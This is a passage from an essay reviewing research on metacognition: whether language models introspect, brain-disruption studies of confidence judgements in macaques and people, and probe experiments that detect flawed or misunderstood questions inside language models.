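Singh and colleagues also tested concept injection with a control that altered only the prompt. Concept injection meets the privileged-access condition by design, but they argue that meeting this condition isn't enough to establish introspection, because a model uses its internal states for everything it does. When it judges whether a film review is positive, it relies on activations that aren't in the text, and nobody thinks it is introspecting. Self-simulation has the same limitation. A model that computes "Fuji" and reports the second letter is using private information about a word, not about how it is processing that word.

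Second-order computation has been compared to what programmers call reflection. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also get descriptions of those values and act on them. It is hard to tell from a report which kind of process produced it. Suppose that adding a vector to a model's activations makes them unusually large, and that a simple rule makes the model write "my activations were altered" whenever they pass a certain size. The reports could be very accurate, but the rule would be no more introspective than the metal strip in a thermostat. The strip's shape depends reliably on the temperature, but calling that shape a representation of temperature adds no explanation unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

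Even the best-controlled experiment that Singh and colleagues discuss leaves this question open. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices, such as which flat to buy, on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person gave random weights to features of the options, and the models saw the choices but never the weights. When asked later how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights driving their choices (0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other). Models without this training could not guess the weights. But training might have stored a fact such as "this person cares about ceiling height", which the model could recall without monitoring how it made any particular choice.

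Singh and colleagues don't have a direct test for second-order computation, but they describe evidence that would support it. If a model had an internal signal for incomprehension, the signal should respond to different kinds of incomprehension, such as those caused by unknown words, tangled grammar and contradictions. Other parts of the model should use the signal, for example to hedge an answer or ask for clarification. The signal should also respond to incomprehension itself rather than to cues that usually accompany it, so it should stay inactive when a rare word is familiar to the model and activate when a sentence of common words makes no sense.

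This is a higher standard than a functional self-check has to meet. A translation program that stops to ask for help when a dictionary lookup fails has a narrow self-check. Singh and colleagues would probably say that a simple causal link explains the request for help as well as a representation of the program's own processing does.

### Knowing oneself as one knows others

Singh and colleagues criticise the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own activations, but they leave room for a weaker view that self-knowledge is indirect. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people learn about their own states through the same kind of inference they use to understand others. Alex Byrne, another philosopher, describes how people can answer "Do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. Similarly, a student could find out whether she understands a paragraph by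 trying to explain it, without inspecting her understanding.

Comșa and Shanahan mention a method for estimating how uncertain a language model is, which is to have it answer the same question several times and compare the answers. They suggest that a model could do this behind the scenes before it replies. If the question asked for a city, the model would answer if it named the same one every time, and say it wasn't sure if it named five different ones. This would be a self-check, because the spread of answers depends on what the model can recall and affects what it does next. But an outsider could also ask the question five times and compare the answers.

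The comparison step might not depend on which model wrote the answers. Comșa and Shanahan point out that any model could take over another model's conversation and carry on as if it had been there from the start. If someone replaced the five answers with another model's, the first model might judge them in the same way. The same process would then produce an observer's judgement instead of a self-check.

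If models monitor themselves in this way, an outsider with the same evidence should do about as well as the model, so a tie between them wouldn't rule out a self-check. Such a tie would make a dedicated internal monitor less likely, and would be a reason to look for the check in the model's general reasoning and the text it produces.

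## Recording from and disrupting the brain

Neuroscientists have come close to disabling a monitor while leaving the monitored process intact, but in studies of memory and perception rather than reading. They disrupt a small part of the brain in monkeys or people and test whether the subjects get worse at judging their own performance without getting worse at the task.

### Separating the judgement from the task

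In a lecture on measuring metacognition, the neuroscientist Fleming distinguishes type 1 decisions, such as a student's answer to an exam question, from type 2 decisions, such as the student's judgement of how confident they are that the answer is right.

Monkeys can't describe their confidence, so researchers let them bet. After answering a memory question, the monkey places a high or a low bet on its answer. *Cognitive neuroscience* (Medical Xpress, 2018) describes a design in which a high bet earns a large reward if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong, while a low bet always earns a small reward. A monkey that can tell when it is right should bet high only then.

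Counting good bets isn't enough, because an animal with a better memory will also find it easier to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore measure the memory first, usually with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of old pictures that the monkey reports as seen, and *F* is the share of new pictures that it wrongly reports as seen. The function *z* converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. If *H* is 84% and *F* is 16%, the distances are about 1 and −1, so d′, their difference, is about 2.

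Meta-d′ measures metacognitive sensitivity, or how well the bets separate right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale as d′. It is the d′ that would produce the monkey's pattern of bets if the bets made full use of the information behind the answers. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, divide meta-d′ by d′ to get metacognitive efficiency, which allows a fair comparison between animals with better and worse memories.

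Suppose three monkeys each have a d′ of 2 and answer 84% of the questions correctly. They all bet high on 59% of their right answers, and differ only in how often they bet high after a mistake (the figures assume that they treat "seen" and "not seen" answers alike):

| High bets after mistakes | meta-d′ | meta-d′ / d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2 | 1 |
| 36% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 59% | 0 | 0 |

The first monkey's bets are as good as its memory allows, while the third's are unrelated to whether it was right. If a drug made the first monkey bet like the third, the first would remember as much as before but could no longer judge its own memory.

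Some researchers also use a simpler index called phi, the correlation between being right and betting high. It relies on fewer assumptions, but a monkey's overall tendency to bet high can distort it.

### Confidence about old and new pictures

In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates* (2017), Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues showed two macaques a list of four pictures, then a test picture and a "not seen" symbol. The monkeys had to choose the picture if it had been on the list and the symbol if it hadn't, and then place a bet.

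The researchers first scanned the monkeys with functional MRI, which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. They looked for places that were more active during memory retrieval when the monkey went on to bet high. For the first three pictures on the list, they found one in area 9, in the upper part of the prefrontal cortex, which covers the front of the brain. For the last picture, they found one further back, in area 6. (The numbers come from a standard map of the cortex.)

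They then injected each site with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons, in nine sessions per site. Silencing area 9 made the monkeys' bets on the first three pictures less accurate but had no significant effect on bets on the last picture or on new pictures. Silencing area 6 significantly impaired only the bets on the last picture. In both cases the monkeys recognised pictures as well as before, and injections of salt water had no effect.

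A year later the group turned to new pictures, for which the right answer is "not seen". Miyamoto, Setsuie and colleagues (2018), in *Reversible Silencing of the Frontopolar Cortex Selectively Impairs Metacognitive Judgment on Non-experience*, found that only activity in the frontopolar cortex (area 10), at the front of the brain, predicted how well macaques judged these answers. Juntendo University (2018), where some of the researchers worked, reports that injecting muscimol into this area impaired the monkeys' bets on new pictures but not on old ones. The drug acts only within a few millimetres of the injection. The monkeys could still tell new pictures from old, so the drug had impaired their ability to judge how sure to be that a picture was new.

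The University of Tokyo's *Neural origins of 'awareness of ignorance'* (2018) compares this ability to Socrates' "I know that I know nothing". But a monkey that correctly answers "not seen" and bets high is rightly sure that the picture is missing from its memory, so it hasn't failed at anything. The closest equivalent in reading is being sure that a word is new. This would help a reader notice unknown words, but someone can know every word in a passage and still miss a contradiction in it.

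The bets also don't establish that the monkeys were aware of anything. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, review other explanations for this behaviour. An animal that is allowed to skip a question might do so only because none of the answers attracts it strongly. Betting after the answer avoids this problem, but a monkey might still bet low because a weak memory makes it anxious, without knowing that it is uncertain. That would still be a functional self-check, but not awareness of ignorance in Socrates' sense.

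### The moment of judgement

Muscimol silenced each area for a whole test session, so these experiments can't show when the area contributes. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) used single pulses of transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head briefly disturbs the cortex beneath it. The pulses targeted area 46d, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in two macaques. The monkeys judged the resolution of images. After each choice, a monkey had to keep its hand on the screen for an unpredictable time to qualify for a reward, and the researchers measured its confidence by how long it was willing to wait.

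A pulse 100 milliseconds after the images appeared lowered both monkeys' metacognitive efficiency compared with sham stimulation, but a pulse 100 milliseconds after the choice did not. Neither pulse changed the monkeys' accuracy, speed or average waiting time, but after the early pulse they no longer waited longer for right answers than for wrong ones. Area 46d therefore seems to contribute to confidence while the monkey is still deciding.

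After the early pulse, monkeys that had chosen slowly also tended to give up sooner. The correlation was weak (about −0.2), but it was absent after sham stimulation. Cai and colleagues suggest that the monkeys had started using their own slowness as a cue. If so, a system that loses one source of information about its performance may fall back on a cruder one, much as readers judge their understanding by how smoothly a text reads.

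Kwok and colleagues compared macaques with permanent brain damage to seven unoperated ones. Three had lost the upper dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, including part of area 9, and three had lost part of the orbitofrontal cortex (above the eyes). The monkeys had to remember where a red cross had appeared and choose that position over another. When the distance between the positions varied, the monkeys with dorsolateral damage had lower metacognitive efficiency than the unoperated ones, though they remembered positions equally well. The orbitofrontal group showed no such deficit, and neither group showed one when the delay varied instead.

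This evidence is weaker than that from the betting experiments, because the monkeys placed no bets and the researchers instead counted fast answers as confident and slow ones as unsure. Answering speed may be a poor measure of a monkey's confidence, since the monkeys' bets in the 2017 experiment didn't depend on it, and neither did the waiting times of undisturbed monkeys in Cai and colleagues' experiments. Individual scores are also not very informative. In the version of the test that showed the deficit, four of the six unoperated monkeys scored below the 95th percentile of scores from random pairings of speed and accuracy.

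### Judging one's chances in advance

People also judge their abilities before they start a task, as when a student decides whether to attempt a difficult article. Miyamoto, Trudel and colleagues (2021), in *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information*, asked people to choose between two clouds of moving dots. In one cloud, it was hard to see which way most of the dots were moving, but a correct answer always earned a reward. In the other, the direction was obvious, but the number of dots indicated the probability that a correct answer would earn anything. To choose well, participants had to compare their chance of judging the first cloud correctly with the chance of a reward from the second. They then saw the chosen cloud again, rotated by 90 degrees so that they could not work out the answer in advance, and judged its direction.

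In 23 people, activity in the left anterior lateral prefrontal cortex tracked their chance of success with the hard cloud, whether or not they chose it. The researchers then disrupted this area with repeated magnetic pulses in eight other people. These participants became worse at choosing between the clouds but could see the direction of the dots as well as before. Stimulating the top of the head instead had no such effect.

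Without stimulation, people did better on moderately hard clouds when they had turned down good odds to attempt them than when they had turned down poor odds. They seem to have sensed that they could see those particular clouds well. Stimulation reversed this advantage, so people took on clouds they were likely to get wrong.

In *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026) gave macaques a similar task. When choosing, the monkeys gave less weight to their own chance of success than to the odds, while people weighted the two about equally. One of the four monkeys took account of its own chances only when the clouds were fairly easy.

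In three of the monkeys, the researchers used ultrasound to disrupt one of two areas in the lower prefrontal cortex, about 12.5 millimetres apart. Over 80 sessions, including controls, disrupting area 45a changed how the monkeys used their own chance of success, while disrupting area 47/12o changed how they used the odds. Neither affected how well they then judged the direction of the dots. The difference between the areas was less clear when the monkeys chose between two sets of odds. They chose worse with area 47/12o disrupted than in the control condition, but not significantly worse than with area 45a disrupted.

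After ultrasound to area 45a, the monkeys ignored their own chances of success and avoided the hard cloud even when it was the better option. The researchers suggest that the monkeys became averse to it because they could no longer reliably estimate how well they would do. This is plausible, but losing the estimate could equally have made them choose at random.

In people, a single area reflected both their own chances and the odds, and its connections resemble those of the two macaque areas combined. A site found in a macaque may therefore not have an exact counterpart in people. Human area 45 is part of Broca's area, which is important for language, but this task involved no language.

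### The frontal pole and its neighbour

In *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition* (2025), Kapetaniou, Moisa and colleagues tested whether the human frontopolar cortex depends on other areas for its information. They applied a weak alternating current to the scalp above it in 39 people. The participants chose between a smaller sum today and ten Swiss francs later, then rated their confidence in having made the best choice from 0 to 7. Such choices have no right answer, so the researchers couldn't calculate meta-d′. Instead, they estimated how much each person valued each option and tested how well confidence reflected the difference in value.

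The researchers expected a current of five cycles per second to improve these judgements, but they were worse than under sham stimulation (p = 0.04). A current of ten cycles per second had no significant effect, but the effects of the two frequencies did not differ significantly, so it isn't clear that the frequency mattered. In a follow-up with 27 people, a weaker current appeared to improve judgement. The researchers suspect that weak and strong currents have opposite effects.

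Brain scans during the task showed that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active during difficult choices, while activity in the frontopolar cortex was more closely related to low confidence. Activity in the two areas was more closely linked when participants gave low ratings, and the five-cycle current weakened this link. Kapetaniou and colleagues conclude that the frontopolar cortex reads out information about difficulty from the dorsolateral area.

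Differences between individuals complicate this conclusion. People whose judgement was poorer, with or without the current, tended to have a stronger link between the areas at low confidence. The researchers suggest that poor judges have to reflect harder. But if the current impairs judgement by weakening the link, the link should have weakened most in the people whose judgement was harmed most, and they tended to show the opposite. Other evidence supports the general importance of the frontal pole. The review *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* reports that patients with damage there judge their own performance less accurately.

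The participants also answered questions about where a character would think a ball was after someone had moved it without her knowledge. The current had no significant effect on this task, and the task activated largely different brain areas from the confidence ratings. These results count somewhat against Carruthers' view that people understand themselves and others by the same kind of inference. However, the two tasks were very different, and the shared inference might depend on an area that the current didn't reach.

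### Performing the check or reading it out

In all these experiments, the disruption made a judgement worse without a detectable effect on the task itself:

| Study | Site and subjects | Task (no detectable effect) | Judgement (impaired) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyamoto and colleagues, 2017 | area 9, two macaques | recognising pictures | confidence about the first three pictures |
| Miyamoto and colleagues, 2017 | area 6, two macaques | recognising pictures | confidence about the last picture |
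| Miyamoto and colleagues, 2018 | area 10, macaques | telling new pictures from old | confidence about new pictures |
| Cai and colleagues | area 46d, two macaques | judging image resolution | confidence, after an early pulse |
| Kwok and colleagues | upper dorsolateral cortex, three macaques | remembering positions | confidence, estimated from speed |
| Miyamoto and colleagues, 2021 | left anterior lateral cortex, eight people | seeing the direction of dots | own chance of success |
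| Miyamoto and colleagues, 2026 | area 45a, three macaques | seeing the direction of dots | own chance of success |
| Kapetaniou and colleagues | frontopolar cortex, 39 people | choosing between sums of money | confidence in the choice |

The samples are small. Testing two monkeys over many sessions can give reliable results for those two, but shows little about how much the location varies between individuals. The methods also differ in precision. Muscimol affects a few millimetres of tissue, while the lesions covered parts of several numbered areas and an electric current spreads between electrodes five centimetres apart.

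These results suggest that the prefrontal areas contribute to the judgement, but not what they contribute. An area might work out whether the task has gone well, read out a signal formed elsewhere, or only turn the judgement into a bet. The third is unlikely for area 9, because after the researchers silenced it, the monkeys could still bet sensibly on the last picture.

There is some evidence for reading out. In the 2017 experiment, activity in area 9 was linked to activity in a parietal area, further back in the brain, involved in retrieving the earlier pictures. Area 6 was linked to a different parietal area, involved in retrieving the most recent picture. Miyamoto (2023) describes areas 9 and 10 as reading out signals related to confidence and novelty. Cai and colleagues also mention recordings from another parietal area, where neurons' activity at the time of a decision was enough to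 predict later confidence-related responses.

But two areas can be active together without one supplying the other's information. A better test would be to silence the prefrontal area and check whether signals about the quality of the memory survive elsewhere. Kapetaniou and colleagues came closest to this test. The current over the frontal pole impaired people's confidence judgements, but the scans showed no significant change in how their brains responded to difficult choices. We would expect this if the signal forms elsewhere and the frontal pole uses it, though the scans may not have detected a small change.

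It is also unclear which areas supply the signal and which read it. Kapetaniou and colleagues cite an experiment in which disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex changed people's confidence without making it less accurate, which might happen if that area only supplies the signal. But when Cai and colleagues applied pulses to a dorsolateral area in macaques, the animals' confidence did become less accurate.

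If prefrontal areas read out a signal from elsewhere in the brain, the self-check is a circuit with more than one location, just as the check in the translation office needed both the program's record of a failed lookup and the editor who read it. A difficult choice or a weak memory would produce first-order signals, and the second-order part of the check would begin where another area uses them to estimate how well the task has gone.

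### From pictures to sentences

For language, much of the evidence comes from recording the brain rather than disrupting it. Electrodes on the scalp detect a positive change in voltage, the P600, around 600 milliseconds after certain problem words. Researchers first studied it as a response to grammatical errors, such as "the child throw the toys", and many concluded that it reflects reanalysis, the reader's attempt to repair the sentence's structure. But a P600 can also follow a grammatical sentence with an odd meaning, such as one about a cat fleeing from mice.

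The psychologist Herman Kolk and his colleagues proposed that the P600 reflects a check for misperception. In the example, the individual words suggest that the mice fled from the cat, but the grammar means that the cat fled from the mice. Either something strange has happened or the reader has misread the sentence. According to this account, the brain processes the words again to find out which, but only if the conflict is strong. The account would also explain why a misspelled word can produce a P600 when the reader strongly expected the correct spelling.

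On a rival account, the P600 reflects the work of integrating a word into the meaning of the whole sentence. The sentence about the cat takes more work because it describes an unusual situation. The P600 would then be part of ordinary interpretation, without any process having to detect an error. If the P600 instead reflects reanalysis, some process must already have detected a problem, so incomprehension would have been recognised before the P600.

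It is hard to choose between these accounts using the recordings, because a sentence that creates a strong conflict is usually also hard to integrate. Comparing errors that readers notice with errors that the same readers miss would help. But even if only noticed errors produced a P600, the P600 could be a consequence of noticing them. It is also weak evidence of location, because activity in different parts of the brain can produce the same pattern of voltages on the scalp.

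People with Wernicke's aphasia, which follows damage to language areas of the left temporal lobe, speak fluently but often with little meaning, and their comprehension is severely impaired. Hulbig (2026), in *The neurological implications of metacognition*, says that many of them have limited awareness of their failures to communicate, and interprets this as a metacognitive impairment specific to language.

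However, these patients have lost much of their ability both to do the task and to judge it. Their self-check might be damaged, or it might be intact but no longer receive information from the comprehension system. What they notice is also hard to measure, because someone with severe aphasia may not understand the question "Did you understand that?" Researchers could instead test whether patients ask for repetition more often when a sentence is harder for them. Hulbig describes a metacognitive therapy that improved naming and discourse in two people with severe Wernicke's aphasia, but this doesn't show that they became better at noticing incomprehension.

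Unawareness of paralysis is better documented. Soon after a stroke, 10 to 18% of people with weakness on one side of the body don't realise they have it, according to Hulbig, and the damage is usually in the right hemisphere. Wernicke's aphasia follows damage to the left hemisphere, so the two groups probably haven't lost the same general-purpose monitor.

The best causal evidence is therefore about memory and perception, and any proposed site for monitoring comprehension is an extrapolation. Even within memory, macaques needed one area to judge their memory of the first three pictures on a list and another for the fourth, so there is little reason to expect either area to check whether a paragraph makes sense. Kapetaniou and colleagues suggest that the frontopolar cortex contributes to many kinds of judgement and draws on different areas for each, such as visual areas for judgements about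 perception. Language areas might supply signals about comprehension in the same way, but none of these disruption experiments tested whether people could tell when they had failed to understand a sentence.

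## Reading signs of incomprehension from inside language models

Researchers can record every activation in a language model while it processes a question it may not understand. They also choose the questions, so they usually know what is wrong with each one. But they first have to decide what would count as not understanding.

### Kinds of incomprehension

A question can cause trouble for a model in at least six ways:

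| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "How far is Cambridge from Boston?" (England and Massachusetts each have both) |
| False presupposition | "Why did Moses take the animals onto the ark?" |
| Missing information | "How much will six trays of muffins raise at $2 a muffin?" |
| Impossibility | "What is the cotangent of −540°?" (it is undefined) |
| Nonsense | "Settling dog transparent?" |
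| A language the model handles badly | a clear arithmetic problem in Swahili |

The Swahili example is the only one where the model, rather than the question, is at fault. A model that points out the flaw in one of the other questions has understood that question better than a model that just answers it. The label "unanswerable" therefore describes the question, not the model's state. Similarly, the errors that psychologists plant in texts are features of the text, not of the reader's state.

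Failing to understand a question is different from being unable to answer it. A model may understand "What is the capital of Comoros?" but be unable to recall that it is Moroni. Someone can also understand "Did we invent math or discover it?" without being able to settle it. Test sets often mix such questions with flawed ones.

Nonsense is hard to identify because a strange sentence can make sense in the right context. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) took 200 sentences from five datasets of odd or impossible sentences and had people rate how much sense each one made, from 1 to 7. The average was about 3.9, and it rose to about 5.3 when a language model supplied a short context. Both raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" a 1, but it scored 6 after a description of lightning that made the objects in a portrait seem to move. "The posterity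 conducts the origin" made no sense in any context the models generated. A probe trained on such datasets might therefore detect strange sentences, which readers can often understand, rather than meaningless ones.

### How researchers grade a probe

The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Ashuach and colleagues' *A* was an example. If a probe gives each question a score *s* for how likely it is to be unanswerable, then, leaving out ties,

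$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{unanswerable}} > s_{\text{answerable}})$$

for a randomly chosen question of each kind. Suppose two unanswerable questions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two answerable ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The probe puts three of the four possible pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.75. A score well below 0.5, the level of guessing, means that the probe tends to rank questions backwards.

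AUROC measures only the ranking. A probe with a perfect score could still call every question unanswerable if someone set its threshold too low.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions

In a 2026 experiment, researchers tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, on SelfAware, a collection of answerable questions and questions with no definite answer. Each model read up to 300 questions, half of them unanswerable, and was told to answer in a few words. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe to predict from it whether the question was answerable.

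On new questions, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, and the results were almost the same whether they read the activations 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through the layers. A classifier that used the model's confidence in its answer, calculated from the probabilities of the words it wrote, scored only 0.54 to 0.67, even though that confidence did distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

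To check whether the probes were just detecting questions the model would get wrong, the researchers trained another probe only on unanswerable questions and ones the model had answered correctly. They then tested it on answerable questions the model had got wrong. The probe separated these from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98, so it wasn't just predicting errors. This supports treating a flawed question and a forgotten fact as different problems.

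However, a classifier given only which words each question contained, with no data from inside the model, reached 0.87. Much of the difference between the two kinds of question is superficial, since one kind resembles trivia and the other philosophy. The probes scored higher, but they also had access to surface cues that a list of words leaves out, such as word order.

### Questions with false presuppositions

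The same researchers ran a harder test with CREPE, a set of questions that people had posted on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Only some of the questions rest on a false assumption, but all come from the same forum, so the two kinds differ less in style. Each model read 500 of each kind.

| Source of the prediction | AUROC on SelfAware | AUROC on CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.77 |
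| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.54 |
| The question's words alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.59–0.88 | at most 0.67 |

Each comparison tests a different explanation of the probe's success. If the words alone did as well as the probe, the probe might be responding to vocabulary. If the model's confidence did as well, the information would already be visible in its ordinary output. Asking the model tests whether it can report what the probe detects. Gemma's replies were informative (0.88) when it was asked whether it could answer SelfAware questions correctly. Replies were much less useful on CREPE, where the researchers asked whether the question rested on a false premise.

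The probes on CREPE therefore detected a signal that neither the vocabulary nor the models' own reports fully explain, but it was weak. A threshold strict enough to let through only 7 to 9% of the false-premise questions also let through only 9 to 27% of the sound ones. The probes could also be responding partly to unfamiliarity, since a claim may be unfamiliar to a model without being false.

### One signal or several?

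A general self-check for flawed questions should respond to more than one kind of flaw. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes trained on one dataset worked on another. The study used six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families, with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Two of its six datasets contained maths problems with flaws such as a missing quantity, two contained questions paired with passages that lacked the answer, and two, including SelfAware, contained questions that nobody can answer.

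Probes trained and tested on the same dataset averaged 0.94 to 0.98. They also worked well when tested on the other dataset of the same kind, scoring 0.77 to 0.97 across the two sets of maths problems and 0.77 to 0.90 across the two sets of passages. Vocabulary can't explain this, because the probes beat word-based classifiers by 0.44 or more on these four datasets. In some of them, the answerable and unanswerable versions had nearly identical wording.

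However, probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one set of maths problems. The models might have separate signals for missing information and questions that nobody can answer. But in this study, wording alone was enough to separate the SelfAware questions with a score of 0.94, so the probes may have learned the style of the questions. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that the words could predict, transfer to the maths problems rose above 0.65 in three of the six models.

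Transfer also depended on the choice of layers. Between maths problems and one of the sets of passages, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 with one choice and from 0.38 to 0.94 with another. In Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the first choice was layer 20 and the second was layer 29. Kamiński and colleagues leave open whether the models represent unknowable questions separately.

There is some evidence of separate signals for falsehood and impossibility. In another 2026 experiment, a researcher wrote five statements on each of 15 topics: one true, one false, one improbable, one anomalous and one that could not possibly be true. Gemma 3 4B seemed to confuse falsehood with impossibility in its answers, calling 12 of the 15 merely false statements contradictions. But a probe trained on its activations to detect impossibility separated impossible statements from false ones perfectly on topics it hadn't trained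 on, and worked best at layer 15. A probe for truth scored 0.93 at separating impossible statements from true ones, but only 0.20 at separating them from false ones.

The direction for impossibility was almost perpendicular to the one for truth but partly overlapped with the one for anomalous statements. If this holds more generally, models might represent impossibility more like nonsense than like falsehood. But the experiment used one small model, and with only 15 topics, phrasing shared by the impossible statements could have helped the probe.

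Ambiguity may also differ from vagueness. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) used invented words, some with two distinct meanings and others with one broad meaning, as "animal" covers both cats and dogs. Adding a word that settled the meaning changed the activations for the ambiguous words, especially in the middle layers, but hardly ever changed those for the broad words. This may be because a model has to choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word but can leave a broad one unspecified. If so, a self-check would have nothing to register when the model meets a broad word.

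### When a conversation becomes answerable

In conversation, people often supply missing information a piece at a time. Kamiński and colleagues created 423 conversations like this. In one, Maria has baked six trays of muffins, with 12 on each tray. She will sell them for $2 each, but first she sets aside a quarter of them to donate. Nobody can work out how much she will raise until they have all four facts.

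Probes trained on single questions mostly failed to detect the point at which a conversation had provided enough information. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models tested, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55, so they often ranked the conversations backwards. In 74 to 98% of conversations, they placed this point too early, usually by one or two turns.

Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93, but a turn's position in the conversation alone also gave 0.93, because later turns are more likely to have all the facts. When the researchers compared only states at the same turn number, the probes scored 0.76 to 0.86. A classifier that read only the words of the user's messages averaged 0.79 on this comparison, about the same as the probes. The information was in both the activations and the text, so these results give no reason to think that the model had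 evaluated its own understanding.

### Questions the model misreads

All these labels describe flaws in questions or statements. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to labelling a model's own incomprehension. They gave maths and science questions in ten languages to reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. The models usually worked in English whatever the language of the question. In one Swahili problem, Qwen3-4B wrote "This is confusing" in its working, then ignored a condition about a bad orange and got the answer wrong.

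Kang and colleagues gave each model every question twice. The second time, they began its reasoning with a correct English translation, introduced as the model's own understanding of the question. If the model failed the first time but succeeded with the translation, they counted the first attempt as a failure to understand. They left out questions it got wrong both times, since these might be too hard in any language. On the easiest maths problems, the translation raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Swahili from 29% to 88%.

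This is a better label for incomprehension than "unanswerable", but the models' answers varied from one attempt to the next, so some questions may have received the label by chance.

The researchers then tried to detect the failures from the model's first attempt. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of understood questions correctly passed, for which a coin toss gives 50%. These are the results for the easiest maths problems:

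| Method | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from the failure rate in each language | 66% | 53% |
| Asking the model whether it understood | 62% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1-mini reading the working | 72% | 52% |
| The model's average confidence in its words | 78% | 70% |
| Classifier trained on the question and working | 85% | 66% |
| Probe of the final layer | 86% | 75% |

Guessing from the language did well for Qwen because Qwen failed so often in Swahili. For both models, this surface cue was more informative than the model's own verdict.

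The probe read the activation at the last token of the working. By then the model might already have written that it was confused, so a fairer comparison is with the classifier that read the same text. The probe was clearly better for gpt-oss-20b on these problems and for Qwen on a set of science questions (77% against 60%). In the other two comparisons they were about equal. So the activations sometimes contained information about misunderstanding that the classifier didn't find in the text.

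A misreading may also leave signs in how well the model predicts the question's own words. Surprisal measures how unexpected a token *t<sub>i</sub>* is after the tokens before it:

$$\text{surprisal}(t_i) = -\log_2 P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) used surprisal and related measures to predict when models would misread idioms, metaphors and expressions such as "Washington" for the US government. Surprisal rises as a token's probability falls, and a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The method used no hidden activations or answers, and it worked better than simpler measures such as the average probability of the words.

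High surprisal, like a reader slowing down at a difficult word, can arise from ordinary first-order processing. It also doesn't identify the problem. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) found that semantically odd sentences had even higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones in the eight models they tested.

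### Information that the model may not use

Like any probe, these may detect information that the model itself does not use. Recognition of incomprehension may therefore happen only in the probe, and even a perfect AUROC would not show that the model has a self-check.

The impossible questions in Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, illustrate the problem. They gave 11 models with up to 70 billion parameters maths and programming questions, some of which broke a formal rule and so had no valid answer. They looked for a single direction in the activations, using a difference in averages, as *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) also did. If μ<sub>U</sub> is the average activation for unanswerable questions and μ<sub>A</sub> the average for answerable ones, the direction is

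$$d = \frac{\mu_U - \mu_A}{\lVert \mu_U - \mu_A \rVert}$$

Before taking the averages, the researchers removed the 100 main directions in which the answerable questions varied, to reduce the effect of topic and format. The resulting direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.94, before the models wrote anything. Yet the models often answered the unanswerable questions, for instance by giving the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, as 0.

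Du and Hu compared the impossibility direction with one that helps trigger refusals of harmful requests. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.09, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Refusal training therefore seems not to use the impossibility signal. The impossibility direction overlapped more (0.40 on average) with a direction that separated cases where a model showed awareness of the problem from those where it just answered. Steering along the impossibility direction also changed how often models showed this awareness, so the signal can affect behaviour, at least when someone strengthens or weakens it. Du and Hu say that "the model knows" means only that the information is present in a form that a simple probe can read.

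In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models flawed maths problems and told them to write "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. On a test set of such problems, the models did so only 17 to 54% of the time. Some invented the missing information, such as a handling charge of $9.99, and others kept repeating their reasoning until they ran out of space. But probes of the models' attention outputs grew more accurate as the working went on, and by the end most could tell flawed problems from sound ones more than 80% of the time.

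Liu and colleagues also interrupted the models as they worked and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of cases, models that would otherwise have gone in circles said "I don't know" at some point. The researchers then asked why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often explained correctly. I don't think this second test shows that the models had already noticed the flaw, because by asking why, the researchers told them there was one. Winograd and Johnston's prompts to children raised the same difficulty.

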